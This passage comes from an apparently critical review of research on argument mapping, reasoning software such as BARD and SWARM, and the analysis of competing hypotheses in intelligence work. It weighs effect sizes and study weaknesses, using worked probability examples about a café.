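The seminar group also started lower, with an average of 15.9 correct answers compared with 17.4 for the controls. People with low scores on a first test tend to improve more on the second, partly because some of them were unlucky the first time. After adjusting for first scores, Cullen and colleagues put the seminar's advantage at 1.5 questions, or about 0.37 standard deviations of the first test. They describe the initial gap between the groups as statistically unreliable, but a gap that large should have been significant with groups of this size, so at least one of the published figures is probably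 wrong.

An advantage of 1.5 questions is still an achievement on a test of unfamiliar passages. It is also close to the average effect that Abrami and colleagues found across all methods of teaching critical thinking, although LSAT scores may be harder to improve than scores on the tests in that review.

Cullen and colleagues also compared essays by seminar students with essays by students in a large introductory philosophy lecture course. Both groups read the same texts for one unit and wrote on the same topics. A grader who knew neither the study's purpose nor who wrote each essay marked 15 from the seminar and 44 from the lecture course. On nine-point scales, the seminar essays averaged 6.7 for structure, 6.9 for accuracy in presenting the arguments and 7.5 for understanding, compared with 5.3, 5.5 and 5.8 for the lecture course. The effect size for the combined score was 0.87, but with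 so few essays the confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.48.

The three marks agreed so closely that they may reflect a halo effect, with the grader forming one opinion of each essay and basing all three marks on it. They therefore aren't independent evidence of three separate improvements. There were also no essays from before the course, so the seminar students may have been better writers to begin with.

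The study's biggest weakness as evidence about mapping is that the control group had no training in analysing arguments. The seminar students were meant to practise for at least ten hours a week, or about 120 hours in total. Someone who spent 120 hours analysing difficult arguments in prose, with three instructors commenting on the work, would presumably improve too. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their design how much of the improvement came from the diagrams.

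### Smaller gains on the LSAT

Most earlier studies of mapping used the California test, and their results may depend heavily on that choice. More recent studies gave students both that test and the LSAT. They reproduced the earlier gains on the California test, but the effects on the LSAT were only a third as large, according to Cullen and colleagues, who cite a 2013 report by Thomason and colleagues to IARPA, an agency that funds research for US intelligence. If the same ratio applied to all 26 studies in van Gelder's pool, the average gain of 0.7 would shrink to less than 0.25.

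Nobody knows exactly why the tests disagree. One likely reason is that the two versions of the California test share some identical or nearly identical questions, so students see some questions twice. Twardy gave half the students one version first and half the other, which cancels out any difference in difficulty between the versions but not the advantage of seeing questions again. Repetition can't explain the whole gain, though, because students in other courses also took the California test twice and gained less.

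Cullen and colleagues also mention that the California test has low internal consistency, meaning that people's scores on some of its questions only weakly predict their scores on the others. This seems a poor explanation for large gains, because random error makes scores more spread out, which normally makes effect sizes smaller.

The small LSAT gains are particularly disappointing because about half the exam involves argumentation (Quintana and Schunn, 2019), which mapping is supposed to teach. Even a large gain wouldn't show that students judge real questions more accurately, because the LSAT mainly tests whether people can see what follows from a passage or what it assumes. Someone could be excellent at that and still be wrong about whether a café will survive its first year.

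### Maps compared with outlines

To find out what the diagrams add, researchers have to compare students who use them with students who get the same practice without them. Dwyer did this in an earlier experiment, randomly assigning 101 students to two versions of a six-week course. Both groups heard the same recorded lectures and worked on the same arguments for two hours a week. One group saw and constructed the arguments as maps, and the other used outlines, which set out the same hierarchy of claims as text.

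The two groups didn't differ significantly on any part of the California test. On the final test, the mapping group got 51% of the questions right and the outline group 50%. On the questions about analysing arguments, the mapping group got 67% and the outline group 72%. A third group, which took no course, got 43% overall and 58% on analysis. The two trained groups combined did significantly better than this group on analysis and evaluation, but not on the test as a whole. Dwyer drew the third group from students who had wanted to take the course but had a timetable clash. Because they weren't assigned at random, the comparison with them is less reliable than the one between maps and outlines.

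The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate advantage for maps. Dwyer calculated that he needed about 40 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but only 81 of the 134 students in the three groups took the final test. The course also had only 12 hours of classes, compared with about 120 hours of work at Princeton. Dwyer limited feedback to keep it equal between the groups, and students drew their maps on paper. Mapping might show an advantage in a longer course with better feedback, as its supporters expect.

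An outline also structures an argument, since it shows which claims support which. The result therefore suggests that boxes and lines have no large advantage over well-organised text, at least in a short course. Both groups worked with some structure, so the result doesn't show that structure is useless.

Dwyer also tested whether the courses had a lasting effect on reflective judgment, meaning how well people reason about problems with no certain answer. The groups did not differ significantly at the end of the course or six months later, although only 40 students came back for the last test.

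Research on mapping has grown since then, but most of it has similar weaknesses. *Charting the field* (2025) reviews 45 studies of argument visualisation in higher education, 34 of which compared groups or measured changes without random assignment. More than half of the studies had fewer than 50 participants. The review calls for large randomised trials with standard tests. The most useful trial would resemble the Princeton seminar, except that half the students would write their analyses in prose and get as much feedback from the same instructors.

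### How much practice could explain

Without a trial like that, the best clues come from courses in which the amount of feedback varied, or in which students improved without maps. Dwyer describes a 2009 study by Butchart and colleagues in which students did mapping exercises on a computer. Those whose software told them whether their answers were correct gained 0.45, and those without this feedback gained 0.22. Both groups made maps, so the maps can't explain the difference. But Butchart and colleagues didn't test the difference statistically, so it could be partly due to chance.

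Practice time seems to matter as well. In the 2004 Melbourne study, the time students spent practising correlated with their performance at 0.31. Practice may not account for all of this correlation, since keen students probably practise more and would try harder on the test anyway.

Other kinds of course can produce similar results. Abrami and colleagues found an average effect of 0.57 in 19 studies that combined discussion, realistic problems and individual mentoring. The Princeton seminar had all three, so its students might well have improved by about that much without drawing maps. Twardy mentions a survey of 62 introductory physics courses in which students gained 2.18 standard deviations with interactive teaching and 0.88 with traditional teaching. Those students were learning facts as well as a skill, so the size of their gains isn't comparable, but the advantage of active practice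 probably is.

Children can also improve by arguing with one another. Iordanou, Fotiou and Zembylas, in *Developing argumentation skills for democratic citizenship* (2026), taught argumentation to 112 sixth graders in Cyprus through dialogue and reflection in nine 40-minute sessions. Some classes discussed soft drinks for eight sessions, then spent the last one on whether Turkish settlers should keep living in houses that had belonged to Greek Cypriots. Afterwards, these children used more evidence and dealt better with opposing views in essays on both topics. Every class had the training, so this is another before-and-after result with no untrained group for comparison, and the single session on settlers may have helped with the essay on that topic. In an older set of experiments, Perkins (2019) found that a short course for high school students particularly increased their attention to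 the other side of a case, which people tend to neglect.

Twardy still suspected that maps were the key to Melbourne's success. He expected that some traditional courses, especially in formal logic, had given students about as much practice without producing the same gains. But he had no figures for how much practice those students did, and he admitted he could be wrong. Dwyer's comparison of maps with outlines tests the idea more directly, and it doesn't support a large effect from maps themselves.

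Practice and feedback probably produce most of the improvement, and maps probably help mainly by making both easier to organise. Drawing a map makes students decide where every claim goes, which can expose misunderstandings that a vague paragraph would hide, even from the student who wrote it. The tutor can then quickly see the mistake and mark it with a couple of letters. If this is how maps help, a university that buys the software without paying anyone to comment on students' work should expect little benefit.

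## Whether maps and reasoning software help during the task itself

An argument map might help someone judge an argument even if it teaches them no lasting skill. For example, a councillor who has to vote tonight on a café's pavement tables might use a map to judge the argument in a letter about them. Researchers can test whether maps help in this way by giving people the same problem as a map or as prose and comparing their answers.

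Few argument maps or reasoning tools have made people more accurate while they are using them. People remember an argument better right after studying a map of it, but there is little evidence that they judge it better. The clearest gains in correct answers come from software that does calculations as well as displaying the argument.

### How a map could help or mislead

Readers of prose often have to connect claims that are pages apart. In *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory*, Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013) argue that people who have to assemble an argument in their heads pay less attention to its content. A map puts related claims next to each other and uses colour to distinguish reasons from objections, so its readers should have less to hold in memory.

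A map can also help people see gaps in the reasoning and help others check it. Cullen and colleagues point out that prose gives writers more room to be obscure, and that people can easily share and change a diagram. If the councillor doubts that people drinking coffee on the pavement will buy anything next door, she can put a question mark beside that claim, and her colleagues will know which part of the argument she disputes.

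The drawbacks of a map are the time it takes to draw and the mistakes people make while drawing it. Suppose whoever mapped the letter combined the café's $3,000 payment and the claim that other shops need customers into one reason. A councillor who learns that the shops are already busy would then reject the whole reason, including the payment, even though the payment is still just as good an argument. She would probably not have made this mistake if she had read the letter without the map.

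### Remembering an argument

Dwyer and colleagues tested argument maps on first-year students at an Irish university. In their first experiment, 131 students spent 10 minutes studying an argument about whether computers can think, either as text or as a map. In the second, 286 students had 15 minutes to study an argument about whether aggression has biological causes, in a version with either 30 or 50 claims. The researchers then took the materials away and asked students to fill in the reasons and objections they remembered.

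| Argument and test | Maximum score | Text | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, 30 claims, in a lecture hall | 28 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Computers, 30 claims, alone in a booth | 28 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Aggression, 30 claims, tested immediately | 24 | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| Aggression, 30 claims, a week later | 24 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| Aggression, 50 claims, tested immediately | 24 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Aggression, 50 claims, a week later | 24 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

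Maps improved immediate recall in both experiments, but a week later the difference was no longer statistically significant. The test may also have favoured students who had seen maps, because its layout was close to that of a map, with "Because" or "But" under a claim and blank lines for the answer.

If maps work by reducing the load on memory, they should help more with longer arguments. Dwyer and colleagues predicted this, but the advantage of maps on the immediate test was 3.1 points with 30 claims and 1.2 with 50. This result doesn't support the prediction, but the difference wasn't significant, so it doesn't show that maps work worse for long arguments either.

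Students in the first experiment also took a comprehension test, in which they said whether each of 12 claims supported or opposed the conclusion. Those who had studied the map scored slightly lower than those who had read the text, though not significantly. Every group averaged between 6.5 and 7.5, and guessing would give 6. With scores that close to chance, the test could hardly have detected a benefit. Even so, students who had just studied a diagram of the argument for ten minutes could barely tell which side a claim was on.

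In the third experiment, students read a text about the right to bear arms. One group then copied claims from it into the blanks of a partly finished map, a second did the same with an outline, and a third wrote a summary. On a later recall test, the map group averaged 9.4 out of 24, the outline group 7.8 and the summary group 4.8. Both structured groups did significantly better than the summary group. The difference between maps and outlines wasn't significant after adjusting for verbal and spatial ability, but it was almost half a standard deviation, so the experiment doesn't show that the two are equally good.

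The researchers also left out students who filled in fewer than four blanks or wrote fewer than four claims. This may have removed different kinds of students from each group. For example, someone who finds it easy to fill in blanks might not have bothered to write a summary.

These experiments measured what people remembered when they no longer had the map. The councillor can keep the map in front of her while she decides, so better recall is of little use to her. The experiments would be more relevant to someone who has to defend a position in a meeting without notes.

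They are also a rough guide to what people might get from maps drawn by language models. A model can turn a letter into a map in seconds, which saves most of the time mapping takes. But the user reads a finished map, as students did in the first two experiments, and never has to decide where each claim belongs. If the model adds an unstated premise that is stronger than the writer intended, as Twardy's students often did, the user will notice only by going back to the letter. Asking the model for a partly finished map and filling in the rest might be a reasonable compromise, since it saves time but still makes the user work through the argument.

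### Early tests of mapping software

*A critical review of argument visualization tools* (van den Braak, van Oostendorp and colleagues, 2006) examined the experiments on four programs: Belvedere, Convince Me, Questmap and Reason!Able. The tests of Reason!Able ran in semester courses without a proper comparison group. The tests of Convince Me and Questmap compared users of the software with non-users, but those comparisons were also weak.

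The program Convince Me lets people enter their evidence and hypotheses, then predicts how strongly they should believe each hypothesis if their own arguments are right. Ten Berkeley undergraduates used it for a set of exercises, and another ten used pencil and paper. Those with the software held beliefs that fitted their arguments significantly better, even on a later test without it. But this measures how coherent their beliefs were, not how accurate. The researchers don't explain in the published account how they assigned students to the two groups.

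In the Questmap experiment, 33 law students used the software for a semester's assignments in groups of three or four, while 40 worked alone by conventional methods. On a practice exam taken without the software, the Questmap students averaged 5.15 and the others 4.50, but the difference was not statistically significant. The students had chosen whether to use Questmap, so even a significant difference could have come from the kind of student who volunteers to try new software, or from working in groups.

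The only experiment that van den Braak and colleagues considered internally valid tested Belvedere, a program for discussing scientific questions. The experimenters randomly assigned 60 students to three versions of the software, in which they recorded evidence as a matrix, a graph or plain text. Students who used the matrix did best on the later test and essay, then those who used the graph, then those who used text, but none of the differences was significant. The students worked in pairs and wrote their essays together, so each group produced only ten essays. An experiment this small could detect only a very large effect.

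Van den Braak and colleagues found significant benefits only in the badly designed studies, but they still thought it reasonable to assume that the software helps, because most of the results pointed in the same direction. This agreement is weak support. Agreement between studies is convincing when their errors are unrelated, but many of the flaws here, such as letting students choose their group, would tend to favour the software.

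Cullen and colleagues announced a better-controlled comparison in 2018. People with no experience of argument analysis learn it from either diagrams or prose, then read short arguments and answer multiple-choice questions about their structure. While answering, one group can look at a diagram of the argument and the other at a written description with the same content. This design separates the effect of the diagram from that of extra teaching or information, which their study of the Princeton seminar couldn't do.

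Even this design tests only part of what the councillor needs. A diagram displays an argument's structure, so people who can see one already have most of the answer to a question about structure. If they did better, it would show that diagrams are easier to read than descriptions, but not that they help people decide whether the premises are true or whether the council should allow the tables.

### Group software for intelligence analysts

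The most ambitious attempt to build reasoning software was CREATE, a multi-million-dollar programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency. It funded four academic teams to combine structured techniques with group work. IARPA's final target for quality of reasoning was an effect size (d) of at least 1.0. Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, note that structured analytic techniques had rarely achieved such a large effect.

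One of the four systems, SWARM, is an online platform where groups reason about a problem and draft a report together. Van Gelder, who worked on it, told the government technology news site GCN (2017) that the approach "requires ongoing disagreement". The team also planned to profile users' strengths and weaknesses so the platform could put together especially effective groups.

*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) reports a large test of the SWARM platform with professional analysts. Groups using it produced better-reasoned reports than the analysts did with their organisations' usual methods and tools (d = 1.37). If scores are normally distributed, a random report from the platform would beat a random ordinary one about 83% of the time. This is impressive, particularly because the participants weren't students. But the platform introduced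 group work, a new analytic technique and new software all at once, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them helped.

The result also measures rated reasoning quality rather than the number of correct answers. *help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence*, a forum post about such ratings, defines an analysis as well reasoned if its arguments establish its stated conclusion. An analyst can meet that standard and still be wrong if a premise is false. Better-reasoned reports are probably more accurate on average, since invalid arguments are less likely to lead to true conclusions, but a gain of 1.37 in quality could correspond to a much smaller gain in accuracy.

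TRACE, another CREATE system, gives analysts tools they can use in any order. According to Xia, Østerlund and colleagues, in *TRACE*, analysts can tag people, events, evidence and assumptions in their sources, rate how credible and relevant each source is, list hypotheses and debate the case for and against each one. They write their conclusions in a report template. Xia and colleagues left the order open because they thought fixed procedures make analysts force each problem to fit the technique, which takes effort away from the analysis.

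*Flexible versus structured support for reasoning* (Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues, 2021) compared TRACE with unaided reasoning and with a technique whose steps people had to follow in order. People using TRACE produced higher-quality reasoning than either other group. An earlier article from the same project (Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues, 2018) also reported that light structure worked better than rigid structure.

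This is a useful warning against assuming that more structure is better. But the outcome measured is again the quality of the reasoning, and a template can raise that score fairly easily. If graders give credit for stating assumptions and considering alternatives, people whose software prompts them to do both will score higher even if they reach the same conclusion as everyone else.

### Calculating with a network of causes

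*BARD* (Nicholson and Korb, 2020) describes a system in which people build a Bayesian network, a diagram of boxes joined by arrows that run from causes to effects. Each box has a table of probabilities, such as the chance of an effect when its cause is present and when it is absent. When the user enters evidence, the software recalculates every probability in the network. BARD's developers tested whether people got the right answers.

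Suppose the café is empty one morning. This happens only if the road is closed or the chain opposite is giving away coffee, and either is enough. Each has a 20% chance on any given day, independently of the other. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%, so the empty café raises the probability that the road is closed from 20% to 0.20/0.36, or about 56%. If the owner then sees people leaving the chain with free coffee, that fully explains her empty tables, and the probability of a closed road goes back to 20%. A network makes this last adjustment automatically, but Korb and colleagues report that people find it difficult.

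*Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of BARD for individuals. Over two days, 59 people wrote reports on three complex probability problems, with two and a half hours for each. Twenty-nine used the software, and 30 had a blank Word document and general advice on reasoning with probabilities. On the explicit questions in the problems, the software group earned 48% of the marks and the other group 20%, an effect size of 1.62. When the score also included marks for explanations and background, the figures were 48% and 32%, and the effect size was 0.85.

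These marks are for correct answers, and people with the software earned more than twice as many as the control group, though still fewer than half of those available. The comparison has weaknesses. The software group had up to three and a half hours of training and the control group one and a half, and the researchers assigned people by the dates they had signed up for instead of fully at random. The control group also had nothing to do the calculations for them, so the experiment can't show whether the diagram helped or whether any software that applied Bayes' rule would have done as well.

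Korb and colleagues then tested the full BARD system, in which teams build networks. BARD uses a version of the Delphi method, where members first work alone, then see one another's anonymous work and revise their own. The researchers randomly assigned 198 people to 25 teams using BARD and 58 people to work individually with Google's office software. IARPA had chosen individuals as the comparison because analysts normally work alone. The table shows the average share of available marks, calculated from the published scores.

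| Problem | Individuals | BARD teams |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 27% | 57% |
| Kernel error, part 1 | 23% | 47% |
| Kernel error, part 2 | 18% | 62% |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 10% | 23% |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 19% | 34% |

The effect sizes for the three problems ranged from 1.4 to 2.2. The teams' lead grew significantly in the second part of the kernel error problem, which contained the same difficulty as the café example, as one would expect if the network corrected a common mistake. The lead didn't grow in the second part of the cyberattack problem, even though it involved evidence from sources that were not independent, which people also find hard to combine.

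Teamwork could account for a large part of these gains. On average, about five members of each team were active each week, and the team submitted either a combined report or the one that seemed best. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five separately written reports will average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean individual score. Korb and colleagues also measured their effects in standard deviations of individuals' scores, so the figures are comparable. Groups don't always recognise the best report, but choosing well among unaided reports could in principle produce more than half of the advantage on every problem.

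Korb and colleagues didn't test groups using ordinary software. They think it highly unlikely that such groups would have beaten the BARD teams, and Cruz and colleagues' results suggest they are right. An agency would still want to know how much it could gain just by putting its analysts in teams, since that would be much cheaper than teaching them all to build networks.

Markers in this experiment graded explanations as well as answers, and BARD gives its users a report template and automatically written text about their network. These features could have raised BARD users' scores for explanation, and the researchers didn't analyse the answers separately. But they did check whether the appearance of the reports influenced the markers. They disguised 30 reports to look as if they came from the other group and found no effect.

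The control group was better prepared than most analysts would be. Its members could attend online seminars on pen-and-paper methods that were, in principle, enough to solve every problem exactly. Their low scores suggest that knowing a correct method doesn't help much if people have to carry out all the steps themselves.

BARD's results are good evidence for leaving the recombination step to software, which fits the research on formulas and experts. They are much weaker evidence about problems like whether the café will survive, because the test problems stated the probabilities people needed. Korb and colleagues compare a network to a calculator, which gives people the conclusions that follow from their own beliefs. If the café's owner puts the chance of a road closure at 2% when it is really 20%, the network's answer will reflect her mistake.

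All these results come from the teams that built the systems. IARPA planned an independent experiment on all four, but its volunteers received no significant payment, and so many dropped out that it ended early without usable data. Korb and colleagues paid their participants and still lost about half of them. During training, 29% of the people assigned to BARD left, compared with 12% of those assigned to ordinary software. Analysts can't drop out as easily as volunteers can, but they can go back to writing reports the way they did before.

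## Scoring evidence against competing hypotheses in a matrix

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), one of the methods that intelligence agencies promote most, is much simpler than BARD. Analysts use a table to rate how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, then prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

In recent experiments that measured accuracy, people using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did no better than people working in their own way. Part of the problem is the rule for adding up the ratings, which ignores all the evidence in a hypothesis's favour. But most of the trained analysts in the main experiment didn't follow that rule.

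### Why agencies adopted it

The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) points out that agencies had long known the drawbacks of expert judgment and intuition. These drawbacks became a political problem after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Significant evidence for the invasion came from an informant code-named Curveball, who falsely described working on Iraq's biological weapons programme (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*). Confirmation bias became a popular explanation for the mistake about Iraq's weapons, according to *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019).

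Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) seemed to suit this problem, since it makes analysts consider several hypotheses and look for evidence against each. It might even have helped with Curveball. Checking how the conclusion changed without his claims might have shown how much it depended on him, though a matrix couldn't have exposed him as a liar.

After the United States made structured techniques compulsory in 2004, Britain and other Western countries introduced similar reforms. A 2009 US government handbook described ACH as "a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data, but Mandel and colleagues note that it cited no evidence. Two of these researchers had worked for years with the professionals responsible for the methods, and repeatedly encountered the attitude that agencies had "nothing to lose" by using them. That would be true only if training took no time and the methods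 never made judgments worse.

### The eight steps

Suppose the café's landlord wants to know whether the owner is planning to sell the business or keep it. With the version of ACH that Mandel and colleagues tested, the landlord would:

1. List all the hypotheses, which should exclude one another and cover every possibility. Here there are two, selling and keeping.
2. List the evidence that bears on them.
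3. Draw the matrix and rate each item's consistency with each hypothesis, row by row, from 2 to −2.
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart. A café can be busy on Saturdays whether or not its owner means to sell.
5. Add up the negative ratings for each hypothesis and rank the hypotheses provisionally.
6. Check whether the ranking would change if a few critical items were wrong or meant something else. The landlord may have only a waiter's word for one of them.
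7. Report the conclusions.
8. List future events that would support or undermine them, such as a visit from a business broker.

Working along the rows is meant to keep analysts focused on the evidence rather than on their favourite hypothesis. The idea of adding up only the negative ratings seems to come from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can disprove a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan disproves "all swans are white", however many white swans people have seen. Mandel and colleagues think ACH misapplies this idea. Most intelligence questions are about particular cases, such as whether a country is building a nuclear weapon, and a single piece of evidence can rarely rule out either answer.

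### How the totals can pick the wrong hypothesis

Suppose the landlord has noticed five things. The table shows how often café owners would do each of them when selling the business and when keeping it, followed by the landlord's ratings.

| Evidence | Chance if selling | Chance if keeping | Rating for selling | Rating for keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She had the equipment valued | 40% | 10% | 2 | 0 |
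| She had the accounts audited | 40% | 10% | 2 | 0 |
| She repainted the front | 40% | 10% | 2 | 0 |
| She stopped hiring | 40% | 10% | 2 | 0 |
| She signed a two-year coffee contract | 5% | 40% | −1 | 2 |
| Total of the negative ratings | | | −1 | 0 |

ACH favours keeping, because nothing counts against it. But the first four items each favour selling by 4 to 1, and the last favours keeping by 8 to 1. If the two hypotheses were equally likely to begin with and the items are independent under each of them, Bayes' rule gives:

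odds of selling = 1 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 8 = 32 to 1

The chance that she is selling is therefore about 97%, and ACH has ranked the wrong hypothesis first.

The landlord could have avoided this by rating each of the first four items −1 for keeping, which would have brought that hypothesis's total to −4. Either rating is defensible, because owners who are staying sometimes repaint, so the new paint isn't really inconsistent with keeping the café, but they repaint less often than owners who are selling. ACH doesn't define consistency, so some analysts may take it to mean how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, and others how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence.

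Even analysts who agree about the evidence can reach different conclusions. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts agree that five items count weakly against hypothesis A and three count more strongly against B. All of them rate the five weak items −1, so A's total is −5. The first analyst readily gives ratings of −2 and scores B at −6, the second scores it at −5, and the third, who saves −2 for extreme cases, scores it at −3. The first analyst therefore prefers A, the second has a tie and the third prefers B. (Mandel and colleagues give the first and third results the wrong way round, but their point still holds.)

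The matrix also leaves out base rates, or how common each possibility is before anyone looks at the evidence. If one café owner in 100 sells in a given year, the odds of selling start at 1 to 99, and the landlord's evidence raises the chance to only about 24%.

ACH also has no rule for handling items of evidence that repeat each other. If the audit and the valuation both came from one routine visit by an accountant, they should count once, and the odds of selling fall from 32:1 to 8:1. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) reports an experiment in which people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated items as if they were independent. They did this even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

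Britain's defence ministry has taught a version that avoids some of these problems. As Dhami, Belton and Mandel describe it, analysts ask how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true, turn the answers into scores from 0 to 4, and add up all the scores. This defines the rating clearly and uses supporting evidence. But adding scores isn't the same as multiplying probabilities, and the method still leaves out base rates.

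### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether ACH makes analysts more accurate. They gave 50 British analysts a problem about four tribes, and half of them used ACH. The analysts averaged 14 months' experience, and the ACH training took half a day. The other 25 worked in their own way but still had instructions to consider how likely each hypothesis was and to say which information was most useful.

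The analysts had to work out a detained man's tribe from 12 characteristics. The Acanda made up 5% of the region's population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The man was under 40, for example, as were 90% of the Conda and Dengo but only 10% of the Acanda and Bango. By Bayes' rule, he had a 46% chance of being Conda, 31% of being Dengo, 15% of being Bango and 8% of being Acanda.

Without the base rates, the same calculation would put Acanda first, at 36% to Conda's 33%, because the man's characteristics fit Acanda, the smallest tribe, slightly better.

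| Measure | ACH | Own methods | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 1.77 | 1.54 | 1 |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Correlation between ratings of usefulness and actual usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1 |

The ACH group made larger errors, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .14). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.02 smaller with ACH to 0.11 larger. So the experiment doesn't show that ACH made analysts less accurate, but it makes a large benefit on this problem unlikely.

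Both groups did badly. Giving each tribe a 25% chance without reading anything would have produced an error of about 0.14, and copying the base rates would have produced an error of about 0.10. Much of the analysts' error came from probabilities that were too high overall. They averaged 44% per tribe with ACH and 39% without it, when the correct average was 25%. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, the gap in accuracy between the groups almost disappeared.

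The totals were inflated only when analysts judged the four tribes separately. The analysts also estimated the chance that the man came from a friendly tribe and the chance that he came from a hostile one, and these added up to 0.95 with ACH and 0.98 without. Support theory predicts this pattern.

ACH did make analysts much better at one task, rating how useful each characteristic was for identifying the man's tribe, probably because they had compared all four tribes on each row. But within the ACH group, those who rated usefulness well were hardly more accurate about the tribes than those who rated it badly. In the other group, better ratings went with smaller errors (a correlation of −0.42). Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH makes people look closely at each piece of evidence but gives them a poor way to combine what they learn. They hadn't predicted this difference between the groups,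 and with only 25 analysts in each it could be a coincidence.

The study is also limited because all the analysts came from one organisation and solved the same problem, so the results might differ with another set of tribes. The assumption that the characteristics are independent is unrealistic too. People with jobs would probably have higher socioeconomic status, so those two characteristics would partly repeat each other and the correct probabilities would change. The analysts who used ACH also didn't rank the tribes significantly better, which matters because its supporters could object that Heuer designed it to rank hypotheses, not to produce probabilities.

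### What the analysts did with the method

Dhami, Belton and Mandel examined the same analysts' written work to see how they had reached their answers. Only five of the 25 in the ACH group relied solely on evidence against each tribe, as they had been taught. Nineteen added up the evidence on both sides, and one used only supporting evidence. The experiment therefore tested what analysts do after half a day of ACH training, which isn't quite the same as testing ACH.

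Ignoring that part of the training was probably sensible, because following it strictly could have left an analyst with no answer. For example, an analyst might rate a characteristic −2 for a tribe if the chance of seeing it there was 10% or less, −1 if the chance was above 10% but no more than 25%, and 0 or higher otherwise. All four tribes would then have a total of −7. In practice, 20 of the 25 analysts who used ACH gave at least two tribes the same rank, compared with three of the 16 others whose rankings could be checked.

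Only three analysts in the ACH group used the base rates, compared with 13 in the other group. ACH allows analysts to use base rates, but people filling in a matrix may overlook information that has no row or column. Nine of the 25 people who used ACH picked the right tribe, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Random guessing would have produced about six correct answers in each group.

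In the group without ACH, 16 people drew a matrix of their own, and 14 of them put the hypotheses across the top, as ACH does. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of whether training in ACH adds anything to what analysts already do, but it can't show whether putting the evidence in a table is better than just thinking about it.

### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Mandel and colleagues had more success applying simple arithmetic to the analysts' answers afterward. The average error across all 50 analysts was 0.23. Adjusting each person's four probabilities to add up to 1 reduced it to 0.15, and averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 reduced it to 0.09, 61% below the original error. Most of the benefit of averaging came from combining the answers of two or three analysts. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent didn't help.

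Agencies could apply these corrections without training anyone, but the corrections are less powerful than the 61% suggests. The analysts' original answers were very poor, and even the corrected average of all 50 was barely more accurate than the base rates alone. Averaging also reduces error when the answers contain no knowledge. Random answers average about 25% for each tribe, which is closer to the truth than most individual random answers. Mandel and colleagues found that averaging reduced the error of random answers about as much as it reduced the analysts' error.

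But averaging also improved the order in which the analysts ranked the tribes, which it did not do for random answers. So the analysts knew something about which tribes were more likely, and combining their answers made that knowledge clearer.

The first correction works only when an analyst has listed every possibility. If a 60% chance that the landlord will sell the café and a 60% chance that she will keep it become 50% each, the total is now 100%, but she may be planning to lease it to her cousin. Averaging doesn't need a complete list, and it seems to work on real questions too. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner of a classified prediction market, where US analysts made forecasts and could see the group's combined estimate. Their forecasts were substantially more accurate than those the usual process produced for the same questions.

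Another approach is to teach analysts a structure that follows the rules of probability. Karvetski and Mandel describe a 2015 study in which analysts briefly learned to reason with natural sampling trees, which replace percentages with counts and, unlike ACH, include base rates. In the tribe problem, for example, 30 of every 100 people are Conda and 27 of those are under 40. Before the training, 53% of analysts always chose the hypothesis they had given the higher probability, and afterwards 83% did. The study shows a gain in coherence over a very short period, not that analysts became more accurate at work.

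### Whether ACH reduces confirmation bias

Heuer designed ACH mainly to reduce bias, and an early experiment tested whether it does. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, gave 24 people at a research company 60 pieces of evidence about the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The three hypotheses were that a crewman had rammed the gunpowder in too hard, that friction had set it off, and that another crewman had planted a device. Participants received the evidence in four rounds and judged how likely each hypothesis was after each round. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) published a journal version.

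Cheikes and colleagues measured bias by the correlation between people's belief in a hypothesis and how favourably they rated the next round of evidence for it. Overall, the correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, but the difference wasn't significant. Among the 12 people who had never worked as analysts, it was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among the 12 who had, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, which again wasn't a significant difference.

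This could mean that ACH helps beginners but not professionals. However, each of these comparisons was between a group of five people and a group of seven. Also, people using ACH rated each item of evidence as they read it, while the others rated everything at the end, when they might have forgotten what they first thought of an item. Nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion, so the experiment couldn't test accuracy.

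Later studies were larger but mostly no more encouraging. According to Karvetski and Mandel, Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people received information. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, taught 191 law students about either ACH or biases in general, then gave them a case with a main suspect and a list of questions they could investigate. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him, so there was no bias towards guilt in their choices for ACH to reduce. ACH also made no difference to how guilty the students thought he was. Only about a third of those taught ACH reported using the matrix.

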